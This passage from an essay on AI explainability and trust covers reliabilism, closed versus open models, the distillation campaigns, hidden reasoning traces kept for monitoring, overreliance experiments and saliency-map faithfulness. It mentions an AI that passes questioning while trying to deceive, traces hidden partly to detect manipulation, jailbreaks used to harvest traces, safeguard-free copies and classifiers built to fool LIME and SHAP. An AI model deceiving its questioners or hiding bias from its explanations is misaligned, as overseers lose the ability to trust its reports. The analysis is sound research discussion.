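- verification (checking that the program correctly implements its mathematical model) and validation (comparing its results with the world)
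- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- expert knowledge

They consider verification and validation stronger sources of reliability than expert knowledge, but do not measure how much reliability each source provides. Each source also needs its own justification, and they acknowledge that they cannot say where this chain of justifications ends.

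The theory fits simulations better than it fits neural networks. Physicists who simulate the weather can verify their program against equations. A developer who trains a network on examples can check that the training code works, but usually has no equations that specify what the network should have learned. Part of the strongest source is therefore missing, and the developer has to rely more on validation.

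*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that good test scores are not enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photos to distinguish people convicted of or wanted for crimes from people with no convictions. It achieved an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán still denies that anyone could be justified in judging from a person's face that they are a criminal. Developers can produce high accuracy through their choice of data and settings, so Durán also looks for sound scientific practice and acceptance by a competent community.

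This verdict is sensible, but it partly supports those who want understanding. One reason to dismiss the classifier is that it judges people by their faces. Anyone who submits a photo knows this, so level 1 access is enough here. If a model used hundreds of facts about each person, its users would have to find out which facts mattered before they could raise the same objection.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021), by Durán and Karin Jongsma, applies the theory to medical AI and argues that trusting its results does not always require more transparency. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends the theory to teams of people and AI. It describes reliability as giving people only "defeasible" reasons to use a system's outputs, meaning reasons that further evidence can overturn.

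### Whether people are any more transparent

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want it for another purpose, such as avoiding discrimination. They may be able to achieve that purpose directly. A lender, for instance, can compare approval rates between groups without interpreting its model. Krishnan also distinguishes the causes of an output from its justification. Pedeferri's summary of the article (2021) compares giving an account of a network's internal causes to describing one's neurons when asked for one's reasons.

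Krishnan does not claim that her case for abandoning the concept of interpretability is decisive. Her approach works well when people can state their purpose and measure it. But Doshi-Velez and Kim value interpretability because it can reveal requirements that nobody has stated. Sometimes the explanation is itself the purpose. For example, US law requires lenders to give refused applicants the main factors behind the refusal, which applicants could not learn from equal approval rates.

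In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) object that people expect more of algorithms than of each other. Human decision-makers often make up their reasons afterwards and are mistaken about what influenced them. One researcher they quote says that human credit checkers are more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed young person than for a dishevelled one. Research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, which Young (2022) describes, suggests that people demand more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decision-makers.

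Zerilli and colleagues criticise a 2018 House of Lords committee report for proposing to delay the use of neural networks in some areas until the networks could produce full explanations of their decisions. They think the delay could keep better systems out of the fields that need them most. They still support a right to an explanation, but want explanations to resemble everyday reasons, such as "Mary stayed in because she is saving for a house". They therefore argue against demanding an account of a model's inner workings, but they do not show that tests alone are enough.

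Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that everyday reasons can leave out what matters most. Before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed and killed 189 people, the Boeing 737 Max's stability system pushed the plane's nose down. In everyday terms, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which had malfunctioned. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can inspect and change an algorithm's design far more easily than a brain, so they are more responsible for what it does.

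In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are, but argues that human opacity is safer because human minds are similar and change slowly, while AI systems differ widely and develop fast. A person's hidden prejudices tend to take familiar forms, but an AI system may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. Hill probably overstates how predictable people are. Still, experience with one loan officer is some guide to the next, and a biased officer affects fewer applicants than a biased model that a bank uses in every branch.

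People also question one another, and Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, suggest questioning AI systems the same way, by asking for reasons, changing the assumptions and checking whether the answers stay consistent. They acknowledge that people can draw on a shared psychology to judge each other's answers, and that an AI system might pass every check while trying to deceive the questioner.

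### Trust in the people around the system

A loan officer who lies about a decision can lose their job. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) points out that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable for its conclusions in this way. This supports von Eschenbach's proposal that the institutions around a system should also be trustworthy. Drug testing already depends on such institutions. Regulators examine the trials, doctors answer for what they prescribe, and both watch for side effects that the trials were too small to detect.

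Shen also distinguishes trust in a tool from trust in whoever uses it. One country may be confident that another's nuclear weapons work but distrust how it will use them. A borrower might accept that a model predicts repayment well and still distrust the lender, and neither testing the model nor examining how it works would remove that distrust.

A refused loan applicant can rely on institutions instead of understanding the formula, but someone in those institutions still has to judge the model. A regulator has to decide whether tests are enough or it also needs to examine how the model works internally, and it needs the access to do either. If it sees only the results the lender chose to share, the applicant has little reason to rely on its approval.

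## The case for keeping models closed

A company can accept that regulators, researchers and customers would learn something useful from seeing inside its model, but still keep it closed because other people would learn from it too. Rivals could copy the model and take the profit, and their copies might lack its safeguards. People could also game criteria they know in advance, and detailed knowledge of a system can help attackers get past its defences.

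### What a copy takes and what it leaves out

A developer pays for data, experiments and failed training runs before it has anything to sell. A rival that trains on the finished model's answers avoids much of that cost and can charge less. If rivals could copy every advance within weeks, investors would have little reason to fund the next one.

Publishing a model hurts its owner most when the model is simple. The lender may have spent years collecting repayment records, but a rival needs only the four weights to copy the model. Publishing the design of a large language model gives away less, because a rival would still need the data and chips to train one. A company that fears imitation may therefore choose a complicated model over a readable one that predicts just as well.

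The law offers limited protection against copying. The law firm CMS calls trade secrets a weak form of protection because a secret is lost for good once it becomes public. A patent protects an invention for up to 20 years if the inventor discloses how it works. But a patent on a network's architecture probably wouldn't stop a rival from training a different network on the original's answers.

Copying a model can put the public at risk as well as harm the owner, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a biological weapon. A rival can teach its own model to program by collecting thousands of the original's good answers to programming problems, but those answers contain little about when to refuse. If the rival then publishes the copy's weights, nobody can recall them.

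How much this matters depends on whether the rival adds its own safeguards. An independently developed model released without safeguards would be just as dangerous, so copying adds to the danger only if it produces capable, poorly guarded models sooner or gives more people access to them.

### How to pass without becoming a better risk

If the lender publishes its formula, the refused applicant, who owes 20 thousand and has worked for 2 years, can see several ways to raise the score from −0.6 to zero.

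| What the applicant does | What the lender records | New z | Better risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays off 6 thousand from earnings | Debt of 14 | 0 | Yes |
| Borrows 6 thousand from a brother to pay off a credit card | Debt of 14 | 0 | No, the applicant still owes 20 |
| Counts three years of helping out in the family shop as employment | 5 years in work | 0 | No |

The lender approves the applicant in all three cases. The applicant can borrow from the brother without lying if the lender takes its debt figures from credit records, which don't show family loans.

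If enough applicants do this, the model's predictions become less accurate even though the model hasn't changed. Say the lender approves 1,000 people in a normal year and 40 of them default, a rate of 4%, which is within its 5% limit. After publication it also approves 200 people who have moved their debts out of sight, and 24 of those default. The rate is now 64 in 1,200, or 5.3%. Tests on past applicants would not have shown this increase, because those applicants didn't know the formula.

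Keeping the model secret only partly solves the problem. The lender has to give refused applicants its main reasons anyway, and a counterfactual explanation would show them exactly what to change. The weakness is that recorded debt can differ from real debt. If the lender closed that gap, an applicant who wanted a better score would have to pay off some debt, and publishing the model would then do some good.

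### Publishing a model and showing it to an auditor

These arguments against publishing a model are much weaker against showing it to an auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential. The auditor isn't applying for a loan and doesn't normally sell a competing model, although an audit firm may have other clients who do. Trade secrets are lost through public disclosure, so they can also survive a confidential inspection.

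The remaining risk is a leak. An auditor's copy of the weights gives thieves one more place to steal them from, and a theft would expose the developer to imitation and the public to copies without safeguards. This is a good reason to control how auditors work, but not to refuse them access altogether. Developers could, for instance, give auditors only de facto white-box access, which doesn't let them copy the weights. The risk of gaming can also justify auditors keeping their tests secret, since developers can game tests too.

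### From o1 to "adversarial distillation"

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, and showed users a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the trace itself. OpenAI explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it wanted to be able to monitor the trace, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. Monitoring would work only if OpenAI did not train the trace to follow its policies or please users, and it did not want to show users an "unaligned" trace directly. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage", and admitted that hiding the trace had disadvantages.

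The point about monitoring deserves more credit than it usually gets. If customers could read every trace, OpenAI would have a motive to make the traces presentable, and a presentable trace would be worse evidence of what the model was doing. Hiding the trace from users could therefore keep it informative for the developer, and for an auditor if the developer let one in. It doesn't follow that hiding is necessary, since a company could show the rough trace with a warning. Open-weight reasoning models do expose their traces to users, as the AI newsletter Interconnects notes in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

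Imitation soon became a more prominent concern. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, OpenAI accused it of using jailbreaks to steal reasoning traces. Google first showed users the reasoning traces of its Gemini models, then hid them. According to Interconnects, the likely reason was fear of distillation.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A busy customer could easily reach the average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, so Anthropic looked for patterns across many accounts. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step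 by step. Anthropic accepted that developers routinely and legitimately use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objected to rivals using the method covertly to gain capabilities at a fraction of the usual time and cost, and warned that the copies were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

Anthropic repeated the warning about safeguards in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026). It said early evidence suggested that new defences had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%.

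In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026), OpenAI described an operation to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It defined "adversarial distillation" as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another. OpenAI attributed a core part of the operation to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, but published no technical evidence for this, as CyberScoop pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

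By November, OpenAI was presenting secrecy about reasoning largely as a matter of public safety. The first heading of its *Combatting adversarial distillation* is "Why distillation is a safety issue". The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises the argument in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). A model that can find software vulnerabilities helps both defenders and attackers, and one that can assist with biology might help someone trying to make a pathogen. The original model refuses dangerous requests, but a copy that has only its abilities may not. OpenAI supported the argument with an experiment on how much cyber skill a model gains from another model's full reasoning traces.

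### The September 2026 advisory and the replies

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies, quoted by CyberScoop, wrote that these campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

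The advisory lists the models each company allegedly copied. It accuses DeepSeek of running campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The advisory adds that the $5.6 million training cost cited for DeepSeek excludes the cost of data obtained this way. The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

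The agencies also suggested that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who are wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. This would be a new kind of opacity, since customers usually at least know that they are getting the product they paid for.

According to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials replied to US officials in Chengdu in July 2026 that distillation is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. China's commerce ministry also made the same accusation against US firms, saying that many had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

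The reply is right that distillation is not illegal and that developers in many countries use it. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to train competing models, and using thousands of fraudulent accounts to get round those terms is not standard practice.

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called theft by distillation "part of the reason", as quoted in Just Security. Anthropic said distillation was responsible "in significant part". Anthropic has a stake in the answer because it supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to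 China and argues that Chinese progress built on copying is no evidence that the restrictions have failed.

The number of exchanges shows how hard the companies tried to copy Claude, but not how good their models would have been without copying it. AsiaOne notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The more serious that weakness is, the less a developer loses to imitation. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) therefore recommends that policymakers establish how much distillation contributes to the threat before they lock in new restrictions. That order seems right, particularly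 for restrictions that would also shut out researchers and customers.

### A design that can fall into enemy hands

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Designs leak sooner or later, and an army can replace a key much more easily than a design. Security engineers still follow the principle, partly because outside experts can find faults in a public design before an enemy exploits them.

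The lender could follow it too. It could publish the formula, require applicants to declare private loans, and keep secret only which applications it will investigate. That choice would serve as the key, and the lender could change it every day.

Language models fit Kerckhoffs's principle less well, because a developer who publishes the weights can't yet expect the safeguards to survive fine-tuning. His argument therefore supports publishing how a developer trains and tests its safeguards more than publishing the weights. It doesn't address the worry about imitation, because the secret that imitators want is the product itself.

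Customers have a more practical complaint. When o1 appeared, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that he found it frustrating to pay for reasoning he couldn't see. The stakes are higher now that models work as agents. O’Shei (2026) argues in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the reasoning trace, though not completely reliable, is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and that a user who can see it may be able to stop the agent before it does damage. A summary may leave out that sign, and the user can't check the summary against the full trace.

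The defences also disadvantage honest customers. 日本時事新聞 explains that OpenAI's newer models discard their earlier reasoning if a developer edits a previous part of the conversation, for example to shorten it. The model then has to reason again, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse.

Open-weight models avoid these problems and have other advantages. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and a business can keep using a version after its developer stops supporting it. Researchers can study the activations without asking permission. These benefits are large for models with modest abilities, but for a model that could help someone build a weapon, they have to outweigh the risk of a release that can't be undone.

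Many critics suspect that companies cite safety to protect a commercial interest. They have some grounds, since OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons in 2024. The usage policies it revised in November 2026 also forbid customers to use its models to build AI that would replace them. According to 日本時事新聞, the ban depends on whether the new model would compete with OpenAI's, so it would cover even a rival with excellent safeguards. But a company can profit from secrecy and still be right that unguarded copies are dangerous. A fairer test of its motives is how it treats people who pose no commercial threat, such as an independent auditor who asks to read the full traces.

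## Do explanations help people rely on the right answers?

Seeing a model's reasoning may help people catch more mistakes, as customers who object to hidden reasoning assume, but an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Researchers have run many experiments on this, mostly with models far simpler than today's chatbots. They usually give people a task and a model's advice, show only some of them an explanation, and compare what people do when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

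### Scoring reliance

Warranted trust varies with a model's real ability, so people with warranted trust should tend to accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines overreliance as the percentage of a model's wrong predictions that a person accepts. Underreliance is rejecting correct predictions. Researchers need to measure both, because a person can avoid overreliance by rejecting every prediction, or underreliance by accepting every one.

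Suppose a loan officer reviews the decisions of the lender's model on 100 past applications, and researchers know the right decision for each. The model gets 80 of them right. The table gives invented results with and without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 12 | 15 |
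| Underreliance | 5% | 1.25% |
| Overreliance | 60% | 75% |
| Right decisions in total | 84 | 84 |

The explanations made the officer agree with the model more often, whether or not it was right. A researcher who measured only total accuracy would see no effect, while one who asked how much the officer trusted the model might well report an improvement.

For yes-or-no decisions, the measures combine into a single formula. If a is the model's accuracy, U is underreliance and O is overreliance, then:

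accuracy of person and model together = a(1 − U) + (1 − a)(1 − O)

The officer's 84 right decisions beat the model's 80. If the officer would get fewer than 84 right alone, the two together do better than either would separately, which Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) call complementary performance in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. But if the model were right 95 times in 100, an officer with the same 5% underreliance and 60% overreliance would make only about 92 right decisions, and the lender would do better without the officer.

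People also sometimes agree with a model by coincidence. If a question has four possible answers, a person who ignores the model and guesses will match a wrong prediction a quarter of the time. When the answer is a number, such as a price, researchers can measure "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the model's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who first says $600,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $800,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. This measures the model's influence, but not whether the person was right to be influenced.

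### Trust on a questionnaire

Much of the research on explanations and trust measures how people feel about a model without scoring their decisions. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a weak correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Sixty of the studies measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires, so the correlation can't show whether the extra trust was warranted.

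People can also trust a system for reasons that have little to do with its explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that showed residents their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated detailed accounts of the calculation, but they trusted the tool largely because they believed it was made by researchers rather than a for-profit company.

People don't always prefer the help that works best for them. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment with "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they see the AI's help, for instance by delaying the explanation. It reduced overreliance, but people also followed correct advice less often. They performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction could easily choose ones that help people less.

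### Apartment prices and a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is particularly useful because the models it gave participants differed almost only in how they looked. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. The predictions were practically the same in every version.

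In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they did understand it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box. Following it more closely would have made them more accurate, because the model was better at the task than they were.

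The experimenters also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the visible formula disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The visible formula made people who saw no warning worse at correcting the mistake, but it made no significant difference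 to those who saw one. Distraction is therefore a good explanation, although all four experiments used similar models of a single housing market.

These results are consistent with the pneumonia case, in which doctors recognised a dangerous rule by reading it. The doctors were examining the model itself, and the experimenters found the apartment model's weakness the same way. They noticed how much its formula added for a bathroom and used that to design the three-bathroom apartment. The formula did not help the participants, who were using the model to price one apartment after another.

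### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Earlier researchers often reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in those studies was usually much better than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their score, even if they don't understand its answers.

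Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME or a human expert chose words or phrases to highlight. For the logic questions, an expert wrote a short argument.

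On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and unaided people 82%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights supporting the AI's answer reached 88%, not a significant difference. On the other tasks too, people with AI did better than either alone, but showing them explanations as well as the confidence score did not significantly improve their accuracy.

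This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the loan officer's table. But on the book reviews, explanations helped people reject wrong advice. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily see most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews, so they learned to rely on it less.

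Better-written explanations were more popular but did not help people more. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the expert's highlights rated the AI's assistance as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. The expert's highlights also marked evidence for the other answer when the AI was unsure, but they did not significantly improve accuracy. Among the participants whose comments the researchers analysed, 138 said they had used the explanations, but only 17 said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning.

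Bansal and colleagues' participants were ordinary people doing low-stakes tasks, and experts might do better. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with more than 450 clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI to establish a baseline and six with AI predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models that made these predictions. They randomly assigned each clinician to see all six predictions with or without image-based explanations.

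Predictions from a normal model, with explanations, raised the clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points above the baseline. Predictions from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. The explanations did show that the biased model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

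This is the most worrying result, because regulatory guidance had recommended explanations to protect against such errors. The study used written cases rather than real patients, and clinicians who worked with one model for months might learn to spot its bias. But a highlighted area shows only which part of the image the model relied on, as Rudin complains, and a busy clinician has to work out what that implies about the diagnosis.

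### When checking costs less than solving

Vasconcelos and colleagues thought people in such experiments might have a sensible reason to ignore the explanations. If reading an explanation to check the AI's answer takes about as much effort as solving the problem, people who want to save effort will accept the answer without checking it.

A simplified version of their cost-benefit account fits in one line. Let p be the chance that the model is wrong, b the value of avoiding a mistake, and c the cost of checking. If checking always reveals a mistake and how to correct it, it is worthwhile when:

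p × b > c

If the model is wrong one time in five and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a right answer earns one cent, checking is worth only a fifth of a cent. A good explanation makes checking easier. The same calculation also implies that people will have less reason to check as models improve, unless the remaining mistakes are very serious.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was usually right four times in five. The explanation was a highlighted path to the AI's chosen exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

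The main results matched the account:

- Explanations made no difference in small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could easily solve themselves, but reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50.
- Written directions ("left, up, right") to the same exit worked no better than having no explanation.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.
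- People accepted fewer wrong answers when a right one earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

One prediction failed. The researchers also expected explanations to help in mazes of 25 by 25, and they found no clear effect there.

This result changed the earlier view, in which explanations seemed to leave overreliance unchanged or make it worse unless something forced people to think. But the maze task was unusually favourable, because the explanation was always accurate about the path and people could look at the maze to see whether the path was possible. A loan officer who reads that debt lowered a score by 0.5 cannot check the figure this way, because nothing in the application shows whether 0.5 is the right amount. The officer could more easily check a note that the model had taken the applicant's income from a particular payslip.

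### The pooled results

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles in which people had to choose the right category. Effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores vary.

| Comparison | Effect on accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
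| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

Most of the benefit thus comes from the AI's predictions. Scores on Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would be less than half a percentage point. Haag also compared kinds of explanation. Lists of how much each feature mattered had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the differences were not statistically significant. This suggests that the format matters less than whether the explanation suits the task, which is also Haag's interpretation. It doesn't prove that all explanations are equally weak.

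*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a broader meta-analysis, compared people and AI working together with the better of the two alone. It covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did worse, and neither explanations nor confidence scores changed this. Combinations did well when people were better than the AI, and badly when the AI was better.

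Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same research and argue that most participants had no chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people found out the right answer after each case. When people got explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.3, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

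It is reasonable to think feedback helps, since people have to discover mistakes to learn which explanations accompany them. But none of the papers randomly varied whether people got feedback, so other differences between the experiments may explain the result. Feedback is also not sufficient, because Bansal and colleagues gave it after every answer and people still did no better with explanations than with confidence scores alone. In some of the jobs that matter most, feedback is scarce. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

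### Reading a chatbot's answer

Most of this evidence concerns models that choose a category or estimate a number. A chatbot's user may ask several questions, copy parts of the answers and rewrite the rest, so researchers have no single moment of acceptance to count. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers had 77 people complete three tasks with a chatbot seeded with plausible false information. They measured overreliance by how much of that information influenced the final answers.

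People who overrelied less tended to read the task carefully at the start, verify the chatbot's response and then work more independently, while those who overrelied more kept returning to the response throughout the task. The experiment did not test whether explanations would have changed these habits. The careful readers may also have overrelied less because they were more careful in general, rather than because of how they read the task.

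A language model's reasoning trace is a harder explanation to test because it can sound confident when it is wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varies the correctness of the displayed reasoning and the confidence of its tone separately to see which one people's trust depends on. The paper also cites earlier findings that users often judge reasoning by whether it looks plausible rather than whether it is correct.

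The maze studies suggest that long traces often won't help, because reading several pages to check one paragraph isn't worth the effort. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly notes that limited time and attention can lead people to accept a model's output without verifying it, even when they have little confidence in it. A link to the exact passage that supports a claim should work better than a long trace, if users open it. A confidence score is even quicker to read, but it helps only if it is lower when the model is more likely to be wrong. Bansal and colleagues had to adjust their model's scores before they were accurate enough to use.

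Many questions people ask chatbots also have no right answer. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) points out that research on reliance has mostly used factual and exam questions, while everyday decisions often involve trade-offs that depend on a person's circumstances. Researchers can't count how often people accept wrong advice about whether to move to another city, for example. They can only ask narrower questions, such as whether someone noticed that the model had assumed the wrong salary.

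### Who has benefited so far

The evidence that explanations help is strongest when they make checking an answer much easier than finding it, the task is hard, and the person has something to lose from a mistake. Highlighted paths in large mazes meet this description, but lists of influential features usually don't. Such lists can still save time. On the two review tasks, around 30% of the people who mentioned using the highlights said they used them to read faster.

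It is less clear which users benefit. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* cites evidence that people who dislike effortful thinking overrely more. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected this trait to affect how much explanations helped in their hardest mazes, but found no such effect. Professional training didn't protect the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study from a biased model. Explanations of the model itself helped most clearly in the pneumonia project and in the design of the apartment experiment, where people were looking for faults in a model and had time to do so.

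These results give lenders a reason to show the full formula to the people who test the model, and to give loan officers a short warning when an application is unusual. A refused applicant has no recommendation to accept or reject, because the lender has already decided. An explanation may still help them correct an error in their file or apply again successfully, but none of these experiments measured that.

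## Do explanations report what the model did?

Most explanations are harder to check than a highlighted path through a maze. A loan officer who reads a list of how much each factor contributed to a decision has to assume that the method that produced the list works. If it doesn't, the officer is misled even though the lender appears transparent. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing something that should change the explanation and checking whether it does.

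### Saliency maps of networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two tests of this kind on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's output. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrew the map each time. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, though it could only guess on new images. A map that describes what a network has learned should look very different after either change.

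Plain gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, a coarser map based on the network's last layer of image filters. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. Methods that multiply each gradient by the pixel's value gave mixed results. The signs of the contributions became random, but the outline of a bird remained visible.

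The outline survives because it comes from the picture. A black pixel has a value of zero, so multiplying it by any gradient gives zero. The loan model would have the same problem. If someone replaced its weights with random numbers and multiplied them by the applicant's values (40 for income, 20 for debt and 2 for years in work), income would usually come out as most important because 40 is the largest of the three values.

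The design of image networks also contributes, because they apply the same small filters across the whole picture. In an area of even colour, neighbouring pixels activate a filter in the same way and get the same gradient, but at an edge the pattern changes. Even an untrained network can therefore produce a map of edges. Adebayo and colleagues found that the failing maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that involves no model. A doctor who sees the outline of a lung highlighted may conclude that the network examined the lung, even though the outline would have been highlighted anyway.

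*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the result depends on the images. In its tests, each picture contained two objects, and the networks were trained to classify only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed, as did plain gradients. Failing the original test therefore doesn't make a method useless everywhere. But someone with ordinary photographs and no scrambled network for comparison could still be misled. Even a method that passes may be wrong, since nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

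### A racist classifier with an innocent explanation

Those maps misled people by accident, but *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how someone could mislead people on purpose. One classifier in the paper used race alone to predict which defendants in Broward County were high-risk, yet LIME and SHAP usually attributed its predictions to a harmless feature.

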